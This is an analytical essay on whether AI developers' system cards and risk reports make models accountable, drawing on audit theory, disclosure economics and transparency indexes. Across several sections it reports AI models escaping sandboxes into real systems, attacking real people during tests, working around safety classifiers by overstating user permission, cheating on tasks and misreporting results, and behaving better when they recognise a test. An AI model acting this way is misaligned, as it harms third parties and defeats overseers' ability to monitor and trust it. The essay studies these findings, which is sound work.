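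Disclosure itself creates other limits. It can harm vulnerable groups by exposing them to hostile authorities. Professionals may show enough of their work to establish their authority while guarding the rest. An organisation can also hide the important facts in a mass of material, for instance by answering a request for records with hundreds of reams of paper.

The remaining limits come from the systems themselves. Seeing the parts of a complex system is not enough to understand it, and people often learn how it behaves by interacting with it. Even the builders sometimes cannot explain a result. Google's engineers had full access to an image-recognition system that labelled Black people as gorillas, yet they could not say exactly where the fault was. Systems also change, so a disclosure describes them at one moment. The biology scores for Mythos 5.1, for example, came from an earlier snapshot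 of the model.

In most of these cases, the information is true and available, and publishing it has hidden nothing, but the reader lacks the power, skill or time to use it. That is a serious objection to relying on disclosure alone. Ananny and Crawford conclude that people should look across a whole system, including the institutions and people around the code. *Transparent to whom?* similarly argues that nobody can hold algorithms to account without a critical audience. This objection differs from Strathern's and calls for different remedies.

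Widder's *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (2024) comes closer to Strathern's concern and deals with model cards directly. Between 2021 and 2023, Widder interviewed 75 people who worked on or campaigned about technology, most of them in AI. When asked which tasks they found a chore, they most often named the paperwork for releasing a new system, which often included a model card. One engineer, the only woman on her team, completed the release steps once, and her colleagues left them to her from then on.

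Another engineer disliked his organisation's model card template because the answers were subjective, and a colleague with the same model and data might give different ones. So his team built tools to calculate as much of the card as possible. This made the cards more consistent but removed a sign that the questions were open to dispute. Readers may learn more from two colleagues' disagreement about whether a use is harmful than from any score.

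Widder argues that numbers and automation have given ethics work more standing in technology companies, at the expense of knowledge from personal experience. A woman of colour working on a virtual reality product asked her team to let users change the white hands shown on screen. She cited research on diversity, then explained how it felt to see white hands in place of her own. Her colleagues said nobody had asked for the feature, and the team made the hands grey.

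This story shows whose evidence counts, but it did not involve a model card. Widder has only indirect evidence that cards push such experience aside, and the paper presents this effect as a risk. Widder also acknowledges how much measurement can achieve. Buolamwini's experience with face recognition reached Congress and the press after she and Timnit Gebru had measured the differences in error rates, and the numbers gave her complaint more force. Widder therefore proposes keeping the measurements and having their makers state clearly what the measurements cannot establish, an approach the paper calls "humble technical practices".

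### Does visibility always conceal?

Making some things visible does hide others in one sense, because every description leaves something out. Strathern says that anthropologists routinely admit this about their own work, and they continue to publish. The claim becomes an objection to transparency only if publishing some facts makes the others harder to discover than if nothing had been published.

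The cases do not show that making some things visible generally hides others. Before ministers began assessing research, they had no better view of how colleagues worked together, and without Google's reports, readers would have known less about government demands. The smile detector in Mitchell and colleagues' sample card is a more direct counterexample, because the detailed results revealed errors that an overall accuracy figure would have hidden. A table of results by age and gender may hide errors related to skin colour, but it also gives readers a reason to ask about them, which a single figure would not.

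There is much better evidence for the narrower claim that whoever chooses the format directs attention away from what the format omits. Google's reports support this claim well because outsiders could compare them with Snowden's documents. The research assessment also supports it, but mostly through testimony from academics, who said their colleagues wrote more of whatever the assessors counted. The home-help example shows how a poor indicator could do damage but adds no observed case.

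On this narrower claim, the harm depends on whether readers can tell that something is missing. Anthropic's September card names the DNA test that the company plans to drop, so a reader can ask SecureBio whether the company's reason is sound, which they couldn't do if the card had never mentioned the test.

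## The case for voluntary documentation

Defenders of voluntary documentation compare it with what the public would know if developers published nothing. They argue that readers can hold a developer to what it has written, that publication by some developers puts pressure on the rest, that rivals and researchers learn from the documents, and that companies have disclosed things that embarrass them. Critics have a reply to each argument. Economists have also modeled when a company's silence reveals that it has something to hide, which helps show how far the defenders are right.

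### Holding a developer to its words

In June 2026, Anthropic disclosed in the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that it would make Claude less helpful to people building advanced AI models, for instance when they asked about training infrastructure or chip design. Users could see when Anthropic's safeguards for biology or computer security took effect, but Anthropic wrote that the new ones "will not be visible to the user". Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, described a "huge outcry" over the policy, which was easy to miss in the card. Anthropic apologised in a statement to Wired and agreed to make the safeguards visible. It wrote in the card's changelog that Claude would now switch to one of its Opus models for such requests.

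Critics can argue from this episode that Anthropic got into trouble because it had written the policy down, so a more cautious company might write less. Defenders can reply that a customer or an employee might have exposed the policy later, and Anthropic would then have had to explain the secrecy as well.

Readers can also compare a developer's claims with its later findings. In the August risk report, Anthropic claimed that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but listed the possibility that they had more than it believed as a limitation of its argument. In the September card, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at completing covert side tasks without detection and at controlling what appears in its written reasoning. It called this weak evidence that the model might be harder to monitor. Readers of both documents can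 ask whether the August claim still holds.

Documentation also puts a developer's promises on record, so readers can ask why if one isn't kept. Anthropic wrote in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that it planned to examine how Mythos 5 had behaved in a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. It published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) six weeks later.

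However, readers can hold a company only to claims that evidence could contradict. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complains that AI companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too general and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. The August claim has this problem, because "unlikely" and "strong" are so loose that Anthropic could keep the claim after almost any single test result.

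Defenders can point out that the figures in a system card are much more reliable than its conclusions. flyingpenguin's critical blog post *LLM Falling Down, Falling Down* uses an analysis by Aristotelis Tzafalias as its example of good practice. Tzafalias set out what evidence would prove that AI had a new capability and compared it with the figures in developers' own system cards. Those figures showed that automation was making work faster and cheaper, as expected. The post concludes that assessments that aren't independent should circulate only as sales brochures, but the analysis it praises relied on figures from documents of that kind.

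### Publishing as a norm, and the price of silence

The researcher David Rein argued in July 2026 that developers could have published almost nothing. Instead, the leading companies now treat a long report as a normal part of a release, and journalists and customers can ask a company that breaks the norm what it is hiding. The norm seems to cover some bad news. The same week Anthropic published its finding about Mythos 5.1, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had become harder to monitor. The company said it took the trend seriously and was still investigating.

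Critics can answer that a company may follow this norm and still leave out what matters most, and may abandon it when competition gets harder. Defenders therefore need a reason to think that withholding information hurts a company. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each gave one in 1981, in work on sellers who know more than buyers about the quality of their goods.

Suppose that each developer's model has a safety score from 0 to 100, and that the scores are spread evenly across this range. Only the developer knows its model's score, and outsiders trust each developer as much as they think the score deserves. A developer can publish the score or withhold it, but cannot lie about it.

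If outsiders assume a silent developer is average, they give it 50 points of trust, and every developer above 50 does better by publishing. Only developers between 0 and 50 then stay silent, and their average is 25. Once outsiders realise this, they give silent developers 25 points, so those between 25 and 50 publish too. The average of the remaining group falls to 12.5, then to 6.25, and so on. In general, if every developer below a score of *t* is silent, each gets the group's average, *t*/2. A developer just below *t* could get almost *t* by publishing, so it will publish unless *t* is 0. Economists call this process unravelling. It ends when every developer has published except any that score 0, which gain nothing either way.

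Publishing has costs, though. Staff have to write the report, and rivals may learn something useful from it. Suppose that these costs are equivalent to 10 points of trust. A developer with a score of *t* then gets *t* − 10 by publishing and *t*/2 by staying silent. The two are equal when

*t* − 10 = *t*/2, so *t* = 20.

Developers that score below 20 stay silent, and outsiders rate them at 10, which is their true average. A developer that scores 15 would be left with only 5 if it published, because publishing costs 10. Under these assumptions the cutoff is always twice the cost of publishing, so companies disclose less when they fear their competitors.

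Readers also have to notice that something is missing. Suppose that publishing is free, but half the audience never notices silence and goes on assuming that a silent developer is average. The other half works out the true average of the silent group. Silence then earns half of 50 plus half of *t*/2, or 25 + *t*/4, and publishing earns *t*. These are equal when

*t* = 25 + *t*/4, so ¾*t* = 25 and *t* ≈ 33.

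A third of developers now stay silent. Their average score is about 17, but half the audience assumes it is 50. If publishing also lowers a developer's payoff by 10 points, the equation becomes *t* − 10 = 25 + *t*/4, and the cutoff rises to about 47.

If a share *s* of readers fails to notice silence and publishing is free, a silent company gets 50*s* + (1 − *s*)*t*/2, and setting this equal to *t* gives a cutoff of 100*s*/(1 + *s*). If system cards became so familiar that only a tenth of readers failed to notice a missing one, the cutoff would fall from 33 to about 9. Rein's point is therefore stronger than it first appears, because each company that publishes makes it easier to notice one that doesn't.

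The model also assumes that every developer knows its score, but some may never have run the test. Suppose that 100 of 200 developers have not run it, and that outsiders can't tell which ones. These 100 have nothing to report, and their scores would have averaged 50. Of the 100 that ran the test, those that scored below a cutoff *t* choose to stay silent. There are *t* of them, with an average score of *t*/2. The average for all the silent developers is therefore (5,000 + *t*²/2)/(100 + *t*). Setting this equal to *t* gives *t*² + 200*t* = 10,000, so *t* is about 41. Developers that scored below about 41 stay silent because outsiders can't distinguish them from those that never ran the test.

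Sellers in other industries do withhold information. *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a survey of research with a focus on health care, education and finance, treats the lack of full unravelling as a fact to explain. AI developers can also leave out individual results, because a system card contains many results instead of one score. Anthropic shared scores on 212 benchmarks for Mythos 5.1 with METR, and few readers would have noticed if one had been missing.

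### When outsiders cannot verify the claims

The economic model depends on developers being unable to lie. Economists usually assume that outsiders can verify a disclosure afterwards, as Glode and colleagues (2018) note. If they can't, any developer can claim a score of 90, even one that scores 10. Outsiders who understand this will ignore the claims and rate everyone at 50. They also learn nothing from a developer's silence. A developer that really scores 90 then gets no more trust than one that scores 10, so it has less reason to pay for the work that made its model safer.

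Penalties for lying can restore some of the pressure, but they may have to be severe. A developer that scores 30 and claims 90 gains 60 points of trust. If outsiders expose only one false claim in ten, the penalty for each exposed claim must exceed 600 points to make lying not worthwhile.

Outsiders can check only some of the claims that AI developers publish. When Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, it reported that the model's safeguards had blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing than Fable 5.1's and were just as robust, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. Customers will soon notice whether Fable blocks fewer of their requests, but they cannot easily tell whether it also allows more of the dangerous ones. The drop in blocks doesn't settle this, because weaker safeguards would have caused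 one too.

The economic argument therefore gives good support to voluntary publication of facts that outsiders can check, such as a score on a public benchmark, but very little to trusting a developer's judgment that a risk is low. Defenders can fairly reply that a false judgment is still risky for a company with a reputation to lose, especially when its employees know the truth, but that protection depends on someone discovering that the judgment is false.

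### What rivals and researchers learn

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment by exploiting an unknown software flaw and had then got into the live systems of Hugging Face. Anthropic responded by searching the records of its own security tests. Nine days later it reported, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, and it encouraged other developers to do similar reviews.

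In August, while assembling material for METR, Anthropic found transcripts that its earlier search of about 141,000 had missed. They included a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. In all four, Anthropic had told Claude it was working in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet.

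This is the best evidence for the argument about learning, because Anthropic already had the January transcript but looked for such incidents only after a competitor described its own. But the two companies made these disclosures in standalone posts about incidents. System cards and risk reports then spread the information further. For example, Anthropic's September card cited the incidents as a reason for raising the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

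Researchers outside the companies use system cards more directly. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses whether AI agents inside the companies could have set up a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It draws on system cards, METR's own tests and information that companies shared. In a June progress report, METR (2026) took examples of agents overstepping their instructions from public documents such as system cards. Outsiders would not normally see what happened in a company's own tests, so a single paragraph in a card can add a case to the record that would otherwise be missing.

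Critics reply that the documents contain too little detail to be very useful in practice. Cotra, who works at METR, often talks to researchers at AI companies who read competitors' system cards and risk reports to learn how others train models to behave or monitor them. These researchers generally don't find enough detail to help them much. Cotra thinks companies need to be able to repeat a method on their own systems to see whether it works there. But this is a complaint about how little companies publish, and Cotra wants them to publish far more. Legal and social obstacles make it hard for competitors to share such details privately, so public documents are the main way they learn about one another's work.

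The economic model may explain why the detail is missing. A developer loses some of its advantage when it publishes a method that helps a rival, and customers give it much the same credit for a general description of its monitoring as for instructions a competitor could follow. The documents are therefore probably better at alerting other companies to a problem than at teaching them how to solve it.

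### Admissions that embarrass the developer

Developers publish quite a lot of bad news about their own models, which a document designed only to reassure would leave out. In one set of tests, Anthropic placed its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and recorded how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. Anthropic also disclosed that Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. This disclosure weakens the good sandbox result, because a model that suspects a test may behave better than it otherwise would.

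Anthropic reported less favorable findings in the September card, including that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. When instructed to assert something it knew to be false, it was more likely to comply if it judged the harm to be low. While monitoring its own staff's use of the model, Anthropic also found it working around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had allowed. These cases, together with some in which it launched helper agents with permission checks switched off, made up less than 0.01% of monitored completions.

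OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra were similarly mixed. According to The Next Web (2026), OpenAI reported that Astra never tried to exceed its authorised scope in testing, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without safeguards. The rate of hallucination, or making things up, fell from 12.2% to 4.2%. Alongside these improvements, OpenAI admitted that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor.

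Critics point out that developers often publish bad results alongside better ones. The highest figure in Anthropic's sandbox test, 39%, belongs to a model that the company had already replaced twice, and it makes the new model look good. The AI news site Transformer said that OpenAI had presumably published some of its Astra results early to reassure people. It quoted Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face incident and was not encouraged that particular kinds of bad behaviour had fallen from a high rate to about zero. The underlying problem, according to Cotra, is that it is hard to tell whether a company's training has made a model safer or only taught it to do well on the tests.

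Companies also have selfish reasons to disclose bad news. *No news is good news*, a paper on companies that face lawsuits, notes that managers often announce bad news early to avoid the costs of litigation. An AI developer may likewise disclose a problem that is about to become public anyway. In August, AISI reported that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 test runs, affecting real people and organisations. Anthropic published its own assessment in October. That assessment may have been useful, but it is weak evidence that Anthropic would disclose problems nobody else knew about.

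Admitting one fault can also lead readers to trust a company's silence about others, because they may assume it would have admitted those too. Garsten's "lightning rod" strategy drew attention to a company's best practices, but a well-chosen fault could serve the same purpose. *No news is good news* explains why this trust is hard to justify. If investors expect a company to reveal any bad news, they will take its silence as a good sign. But companies with bad news can stay silent too, so investors who reward silence will also reward companies that hide things.

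Defenders can accept this and still say that some admissions are worth more than others. The most informative ones concern a current model, come before outsiders could have found the problem, and aren't part of a story of improvement. Anthropic's report, published when it released Mythos 5.1, that the model was less honest under pressure than its earlier models fits this description well. The workarounds are also good evidence of candour, since only Anthropic could have seen them in its internal monitoring. Admissions also give readers something to follow up. OpenAI has reported that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor, so it will find it awkward to drop the subject from its next system card, at least if enough readers remember to look for it.

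## Whether a critique of public-sector audit fits AI companies

Power and Strathern wrote mainly about universities, hospitals and councils, which had to accept checks designed by someone with authority over them. An AI developer is a powerful company that, apart from some legal duties, reports on itself voluntarily. Power and Strathern's explanation of what goes wrong when a strong inspector judges a weaker institution may not apply to a developer that is more powerful than the people who read its reports.

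### The company has the upper hand

British universities and councils could not safely ignore their assessors, while readers of a system card have no such power over the developer. A customer can buy from a competitor and a journalist can ask questions, but neither can force the developer to release a missing test result.

Power and Strathern worried that crude measures would push good professionals into doing worse work. With AI, the bigger worry is that the company will choose measures that make it look good. Much of Power's remedy doesn't apply to AI companies either. He wanted people close to the work to have more room to judge it themselves, but a developer's staff already choose the tests and interpret the results.

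A developer also picks its own format, whereas university departments all submitted the same kinds of evidence, so the assessors could compare them. In its report on Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, Anthropic said it had removed some text because publication would reveal commercially sensitive information "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit". Anthropic made this judgment itself, while a council could not have dropped an embarrassing indicator on those grounds. But a company that writes its own template can report a problem that no official has thought of yet, and a council with 152 compulsory indicators had little reason to volunteer another.

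### A voluntary scheme for factories

Power's closest precedent comes from industry. In 1993 the European Community created the Eco-Management and Audit Scheme (EMAS), and from 1995 companies could volunteer their industrial sites for it. The company reviewed how a site, such as a paint factory, affected its surroundings. It then adopted a policy and targets, set up a system to manage them, and had the system audited. Finally, it wrote a short public statement with figures such as emissions, waste and energy use. An outside verifier, whom the company paid, checked the statement and the system.

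EMAS set no general limit on how much a factory could pollute, so a site that polluted heavily but legally could join if the company committed to improving and described the site accurately. Verifiers reported defects and disagreements to the company's managers and could not disclose what they had learned without the managers' permission. The public saw only the limited statement that resulted. Maltby quotes Power's view that such audits give an activity legitimacy because the public believes somebody is performing it, even if its substance stays invisible.

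METR's summary of its tests of Mythos 5.2 is a rough modern parallel. METR was not paid, so it lacked an EMAS verifier's most obvious reason to please the client, but it still depended on Anthropic for access, and Anthropic could edit the summary. EMAS was stricter in other ways. Its verifiers needed accreditation and had to check that the statement covered every significant environmental issue at the site. METR's agreement covered only AI research and development, so its sign-off did not show whether the chapters on biology or computer security had gaps.

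The precedent supports Power's argument that outsiders can approve a company's procedures without establishing how much harm the company does. But it also shows that a voluntary scheme need not let companies control the format of their reports, since companies chose whether to join EMAS but its rules determined what participants had to report.

### No agreed unit of danger

EMAS verifiers had an easier subject, because two competent people who measure the sulphur dioxide coming out of a chimney should get about the same answer. Nobody has a comparable way to measure the danger that a model will help someone build a weapon or escape its developer's control. Osborne and Barez (2026), in *Expert Comment*, describe an urgent need for better tools to measure the safety of advanced AI. For now, developers use scores as proxies for danger, and people disagree about what the scores mean, as METR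 and Anthropic did over automated research.

Power argued that value-for-money audits emphasized costs and outputs over effectiveness, and this criticism applies at least as well to AI companies as it did to hospitals. His later claim that people come to accept distorted numbers through years of repetition fits less well. British research assessments took place about every four years, whereas AI developers replace tests and thresholds within months, so their staff have hardly had time to mistake any one score for a plain fact. These frequent changes also prevent readers from following the same measure long enough to see a trend.

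### Outsiders can test the model themselves

Anyone with an account and some money can test a released model, whereas BCCI's depositors could not inspect its loans and a school-leaver cannot try out a university's research culture. Two days after Anthropic released the 5.2 models, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reported results from tasks that tempt a model to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time on average, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next best model. Fable looked so honest that peralice at first suspected the graders of wrongly marking some runs as cheating, but a closer look showed that it had misreported the numbers used in its own code.

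Outsiders can also discover things that no test would reveal. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) reports that independent researchers found that OpenAI's agents had attacked the software service RubyGems in May. Power's argument about obscurity assumes that readers cannot check an audit against the thing the auditors examined, but readers often can when that thing is a released AI model.

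Outside testing has limits. Safeguards in the public version of a model block some tests, outsiders seldom get to try the models a company keeps for its own use, and they cannot see records of how customers and staff use the models. Outside testing therefore weakens Power's critique for claims about how a released model behaves, but much less for claims about unreleased models or the company's own conduct.

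### Maltby's case against the audit society

In a 2007 working paper, Maltby attacks Power's thesis itself. Power declined to define audit, arguing that the idea of audit matters more than what auditors do. Maltby replies that almost anything can then serve as evidence, citing a personal trainer who advertises an "audit" of customers' muscles. A critic of AI documentation who adopts Power's loose usage could make the same mistake by treating a company's own benchmark scores and an outsider's investigation as a single ritual.

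Maltby also finds little evidence that audit exploded. Hood and colleagues studied public management in eight countries in 2004 and found that the role of audit had not grown dramatically and had even declined. They suggested that Power's thesis was "a textbook case of selection on the dependent variable", meaning that it relied on cases where audit had spread and neglected the rest. In 2003 Power had told researchers to focus on evidence of negative consequences, which risks the same error. Critics of AI documentation face this risk too, because even collecting every misleading system card would not show how often system cards mislead.

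Power's account also leaves out the people who would gain from better audits, such as employees and creditors who could have reduced their losses if auditors had warned them earlier. Maltby shows that audit has sometimes served such people well. In the mid-nineteenth century, cotton companies in Oldham, a town in northern England, gave shareholders one vote each, however many shares they held. Ordinary shareholders acted as auditors, and local newspapers published the accounts. By the end of the century, large investors had bought out the small ones, and they preferred financial controls and inside knowledge to audits. The early shareholders who relied on the accounts also supplied the auditors and held the votes, whereas readers of a system card do neither.

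Even an audit that a company pays for can produce unwelcome results. Maltby's example is a 1997 report by the accountancy firm Ernst & Young, which described lethal dangers to workers at a factory in Vietnam that made Nike shoes. But Ernst & Young wrote the report for Nike's internal use, and the public learned of it through a leak, so the case gives no reason to expect companies to publish such findings.

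Maltby ends by calling the complaints of academics, doctors and civil servants "a stifled chorus of fury at being made accountable". This is unfair to Power, who thought that Britain needed demanding audits, but Maltby is right that the evidence is biased, since much of it comes from people who disliked being inspected. The debate about AI has less of this bias, because many of the critics are outsiders who want developers to disclose more. Developers are more likely than these critics to have a selfish reason to call outside checks an empty ritual.

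### Power's own second thoughts

In *Afterword Audit Society 2.0?*, Power (2022) also questions whether the thesis still holds now that so much of life is digital. He concludes that researchers need to work out how to adjust it for "surveillance capitalism", a term for businesses that profit from collecting data about people's behaviour. He also thinks the boundaries between accounting, security and surveillance are blurring.

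The auditors in Power's earlier work depended on records that staff had prepared for them. An AI developer whose computers log everything can search the logs instead. When Anthropic searched its transcripts for security incidents, it did not have to rely on a small sample, as a financial auditor would. Such a search can reveal much more than an inspection of procedures. But the company owns the logs, so outsiders usually see only its summary of them.

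### When the model recognises the test

Power's argument already allowed for people who react to a check, such as teachers who prepare better lessons when they expect an inspector. With AI, the model itself can also react, because it may detect from the wording of a task, or from something artificial about the situation, that it is being tested.

On 2 December, AISI discussed its tests of unreleased models in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96% of runs in one test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). In the technical report behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that let people monitor AI are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

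Other developers' models do this too. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that the laboratory Neo Research found that Chinese models, including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, could tell when they were being evaluated. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the level of American models in a few months.

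A model that considers whether it is being tested may dismiss the idea, or may behave the same either way. Anthropic has tried to measure how often the suspicion affects what a model does. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed each transcript from an automated audit of its behaviour, and a judge then scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model privately treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a real choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. However, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) complains that the system card gives almost no estimate of how the behaviour changed, or even whether it improved or worsened.

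A simple calculation shows why readers need that estimate. Suppose that a model misbehaves at rate *p* when it thinks a task is real and at rate *q* when it thinks the task is a test. It takes a share *a* of tests for tests, and wrongly takes a share *b* of real tasks for tests. Then

reported rate = *aq* + (1 − *a*)*p*

rate in real use = *bq* + (1 − *b*)*p*

and the reported rate is too low by (*a* − *b*)(*p* − *q*). The error disappears if the model cannot tell tests from real tasks (*a* = *b*), or if it behaves the same in both (*p* = *q*).

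An experiment by peralice gives an idea of how large the error might be. On one task, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when peralice added a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. With the same sentence, Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. If *p* is 34%, *q* is 7%, and the model recognises 80% of tests but mistakes 10% of real tasks for tests, the developer would report a cheating rate of about 12%, while the rate in real use would be about 31%. A reader who saw only the reported rate would have no way to estimate the rate in real use. The 80% and 10% are invented, and peralice called the work very tentative and had picked a task where the effect was likely to show.

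Tests can also understate how well models behave in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated did not significantly change the results, but telling it what the evaluation was for did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose shifted the results in opposite directions. This may help explain peralice's result, because the added sentence hinted at what the benchmark measured. It also means that readers cannot use the 96% figure to work out how far to adjust a score, or in which direction.

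Bad behaviour in a test remains informative. In an AISI test in July, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They therefore advise evaluators to count such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

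Good behaviour is harder to interpret, because a well-behaved model and one that has recognised the test can produce the same score. Tests of dangerous knowledge have a similar weakness, because a model could deliberately give a wrong answer to a virology question it understands. But it cannot answer a question it doesn't understand just by recognising the test, so a high score for a dangerous skill is more reliable than a low one. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on the possibility of deliberate wrong answers in its chapter on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

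Comparisons between models also become less reliable, because if each new model recognises more tests, its reported rate of misbehaviour can fall even though its behaviour in real use stays the same. With the rates above, a model that never recognised a test would score 34% and one that always did would score 7%. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 when they investigated the July incident, but disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or awareness of the evaluation.

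The most direct remedy is to compare tests with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, and OpenAI has begun to track the difference. But that takes records that only the developer holds, so outsiders lose some of the advantage of being able to test a released model. AI developers admit that their results may be wrong, though they often cannot tell readers by how much. In its August risk report, for example, Anthropic listed as a limitation of its argument the possibility that its models recognise tests more often than it believes. Strathern's academics, by contrast, knew what their indicators missed and kept quiet about it in their submissions.

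### Which of Power's predictions carry over

Three of Power's predictions transfer to AI developers:

- **Reviewers depend on the organisation's own systems and records.** METR relied heavily on material from Anthropic, and only developers can compare tests with real use on a large scale.
- **The thing under examination adapts to the examination.** Some models behave differently when they recognise a test, although nobody has established how much of this comes from developers training models to do well on tests.
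- **Readers cannot tell how much certainty lies behind a verdict.** System cards contain far more numbers than a financial auditor's opinion, but test recognition adds an error of unknown size.

Three do not transfer, or do so only weakly:

- **A distrustful authority imposes the checks.** Developers volunteer much of their documentation and choose its format, so critics should look for flattering selection before they look for damage to good work.
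- **Outside reviewers examine procedures instead of the work itself.** METR, AISI and independent researchers all test models directly.
- **A published check discourages further questions.** Among specialists, the opposite happened with the 5.2 models. Mowshowitz published a critical review of the system card, section by section, two days after its release, and cheema's complaint followed the next day.

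Three remain untested:

- **Documentation reassures the general public more than the evidence justifies.** Specialist critics are a poor guide to what other people believe, and a test would have to compare the public's beliefs with what the documents establish.
- **Documentation grows mainly after a loss of trust.** A fair test would also have to include quiet periods, or it would repeat the selection error that Hood and colleagues described.
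- **Failures lead to more checks without anyone asking whether checks could have caught the problem.** AISI's investigation of the July incident did ask what such tests can establish, but one case cannot settle how developers and governments usually respond.

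## What the documents leave out

Developers seldom say what their documentation omits. Outsiders can find the gaps by listing what they want to know and checking how much of it a developer has published. The best-known attempt is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers from Stanford and other American universities have produced three times since 2023. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, that can support many products.

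### A hundred yes-or-no questions

The Index scores each company on 100 questions, called indicators, about its flagship model. A company gets a point for each indicator if it has published enough detail. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators cover what went into the model, such as data, computing power and labour. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its abilities, risks and safeguards, and the other 36 cover how people use it and how the company responds to problems. One indicator covers the five largest sources of licensed training data. Another covers whether the company tested the model for risks before release and published the results when it released the model.

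Two researchers score every answer separately and settle their disagreements by discussion. The company then sees its scores and can contest them or disclose more. In 2025 this stage raised the average score by almost ten points, so a score partly reflects how willing a company is to engage with the researchers.

The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.7 in 2025. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), gave IBM 95, the highest score so far. Elon Musk's xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for last with 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low ranking but gain little from a high one.

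Companies disclosed least about the make-up of their training data, such as its size and languages, earning 15% of the available points on average. They earned 25% for data on how people use their models, 26% for computing power and 29% for the models' impact. Ten of the 13 companies published none of the main facts about the environmental impact of building their models. But they averaged around 70% for both acceptable-use policies and information about releases. Customers need some of that information to use the product, and clear terms of use can help a company defend itself in court.

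Twelve companies published tests of what their models could do, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and reported the results when the model came out. Three companies published evidence of how well their safeguards worked, and only IBM released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat its risk tests. No company adequately disclosed how much of its test material was also in the training data. That omission makes the published scores harder to interpret, because a model may score better on questions it has already seen.

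### How much of the fall is real

The drop from 58 to 40.7 looks like a sharp retreat, but the researchers scored different companies in the two years. Nine companies appear in both editions:

| Company | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 |
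| Mistral | 55 | 18 |
| **Average of the nine** | **55** | **49** |

The average for the nine companies that stayed in the Index fell by about six points, roughly a third of the headline drop. The rest of the drop came from changes in which companies the Index covered. The five developers that left after 2024 had averaged about 63, while the four that joined (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged about 22. The six-point figure understates the typical company's decline, because IBM's gain of 31 points cancels out Meta's loss of 29. The median score of the nine fell from 55 to 41.

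The indicators changed as well. Only nine of the 100 stayed the same, and 55 were completely new. Some became stricter. A company could once earn a point for a vague description of its model's abilities, such as "text generation", but now has to list the abilities it deliberately trained for. Others became easier, because a company can now earn a point by naming a supplier that holds information the company lacks. A company's score could therefore have risen or fallen even if it published the same information.

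The researchers also wrote the 2025 reports for Anthropic and Mistral, which had written their own the year before. That year, companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as the others. Part of that gap probably reflects a real difference in openness. On six indicators that anyone could check, such as whether the company had released the model's weights, companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 points and the rest 3.5.

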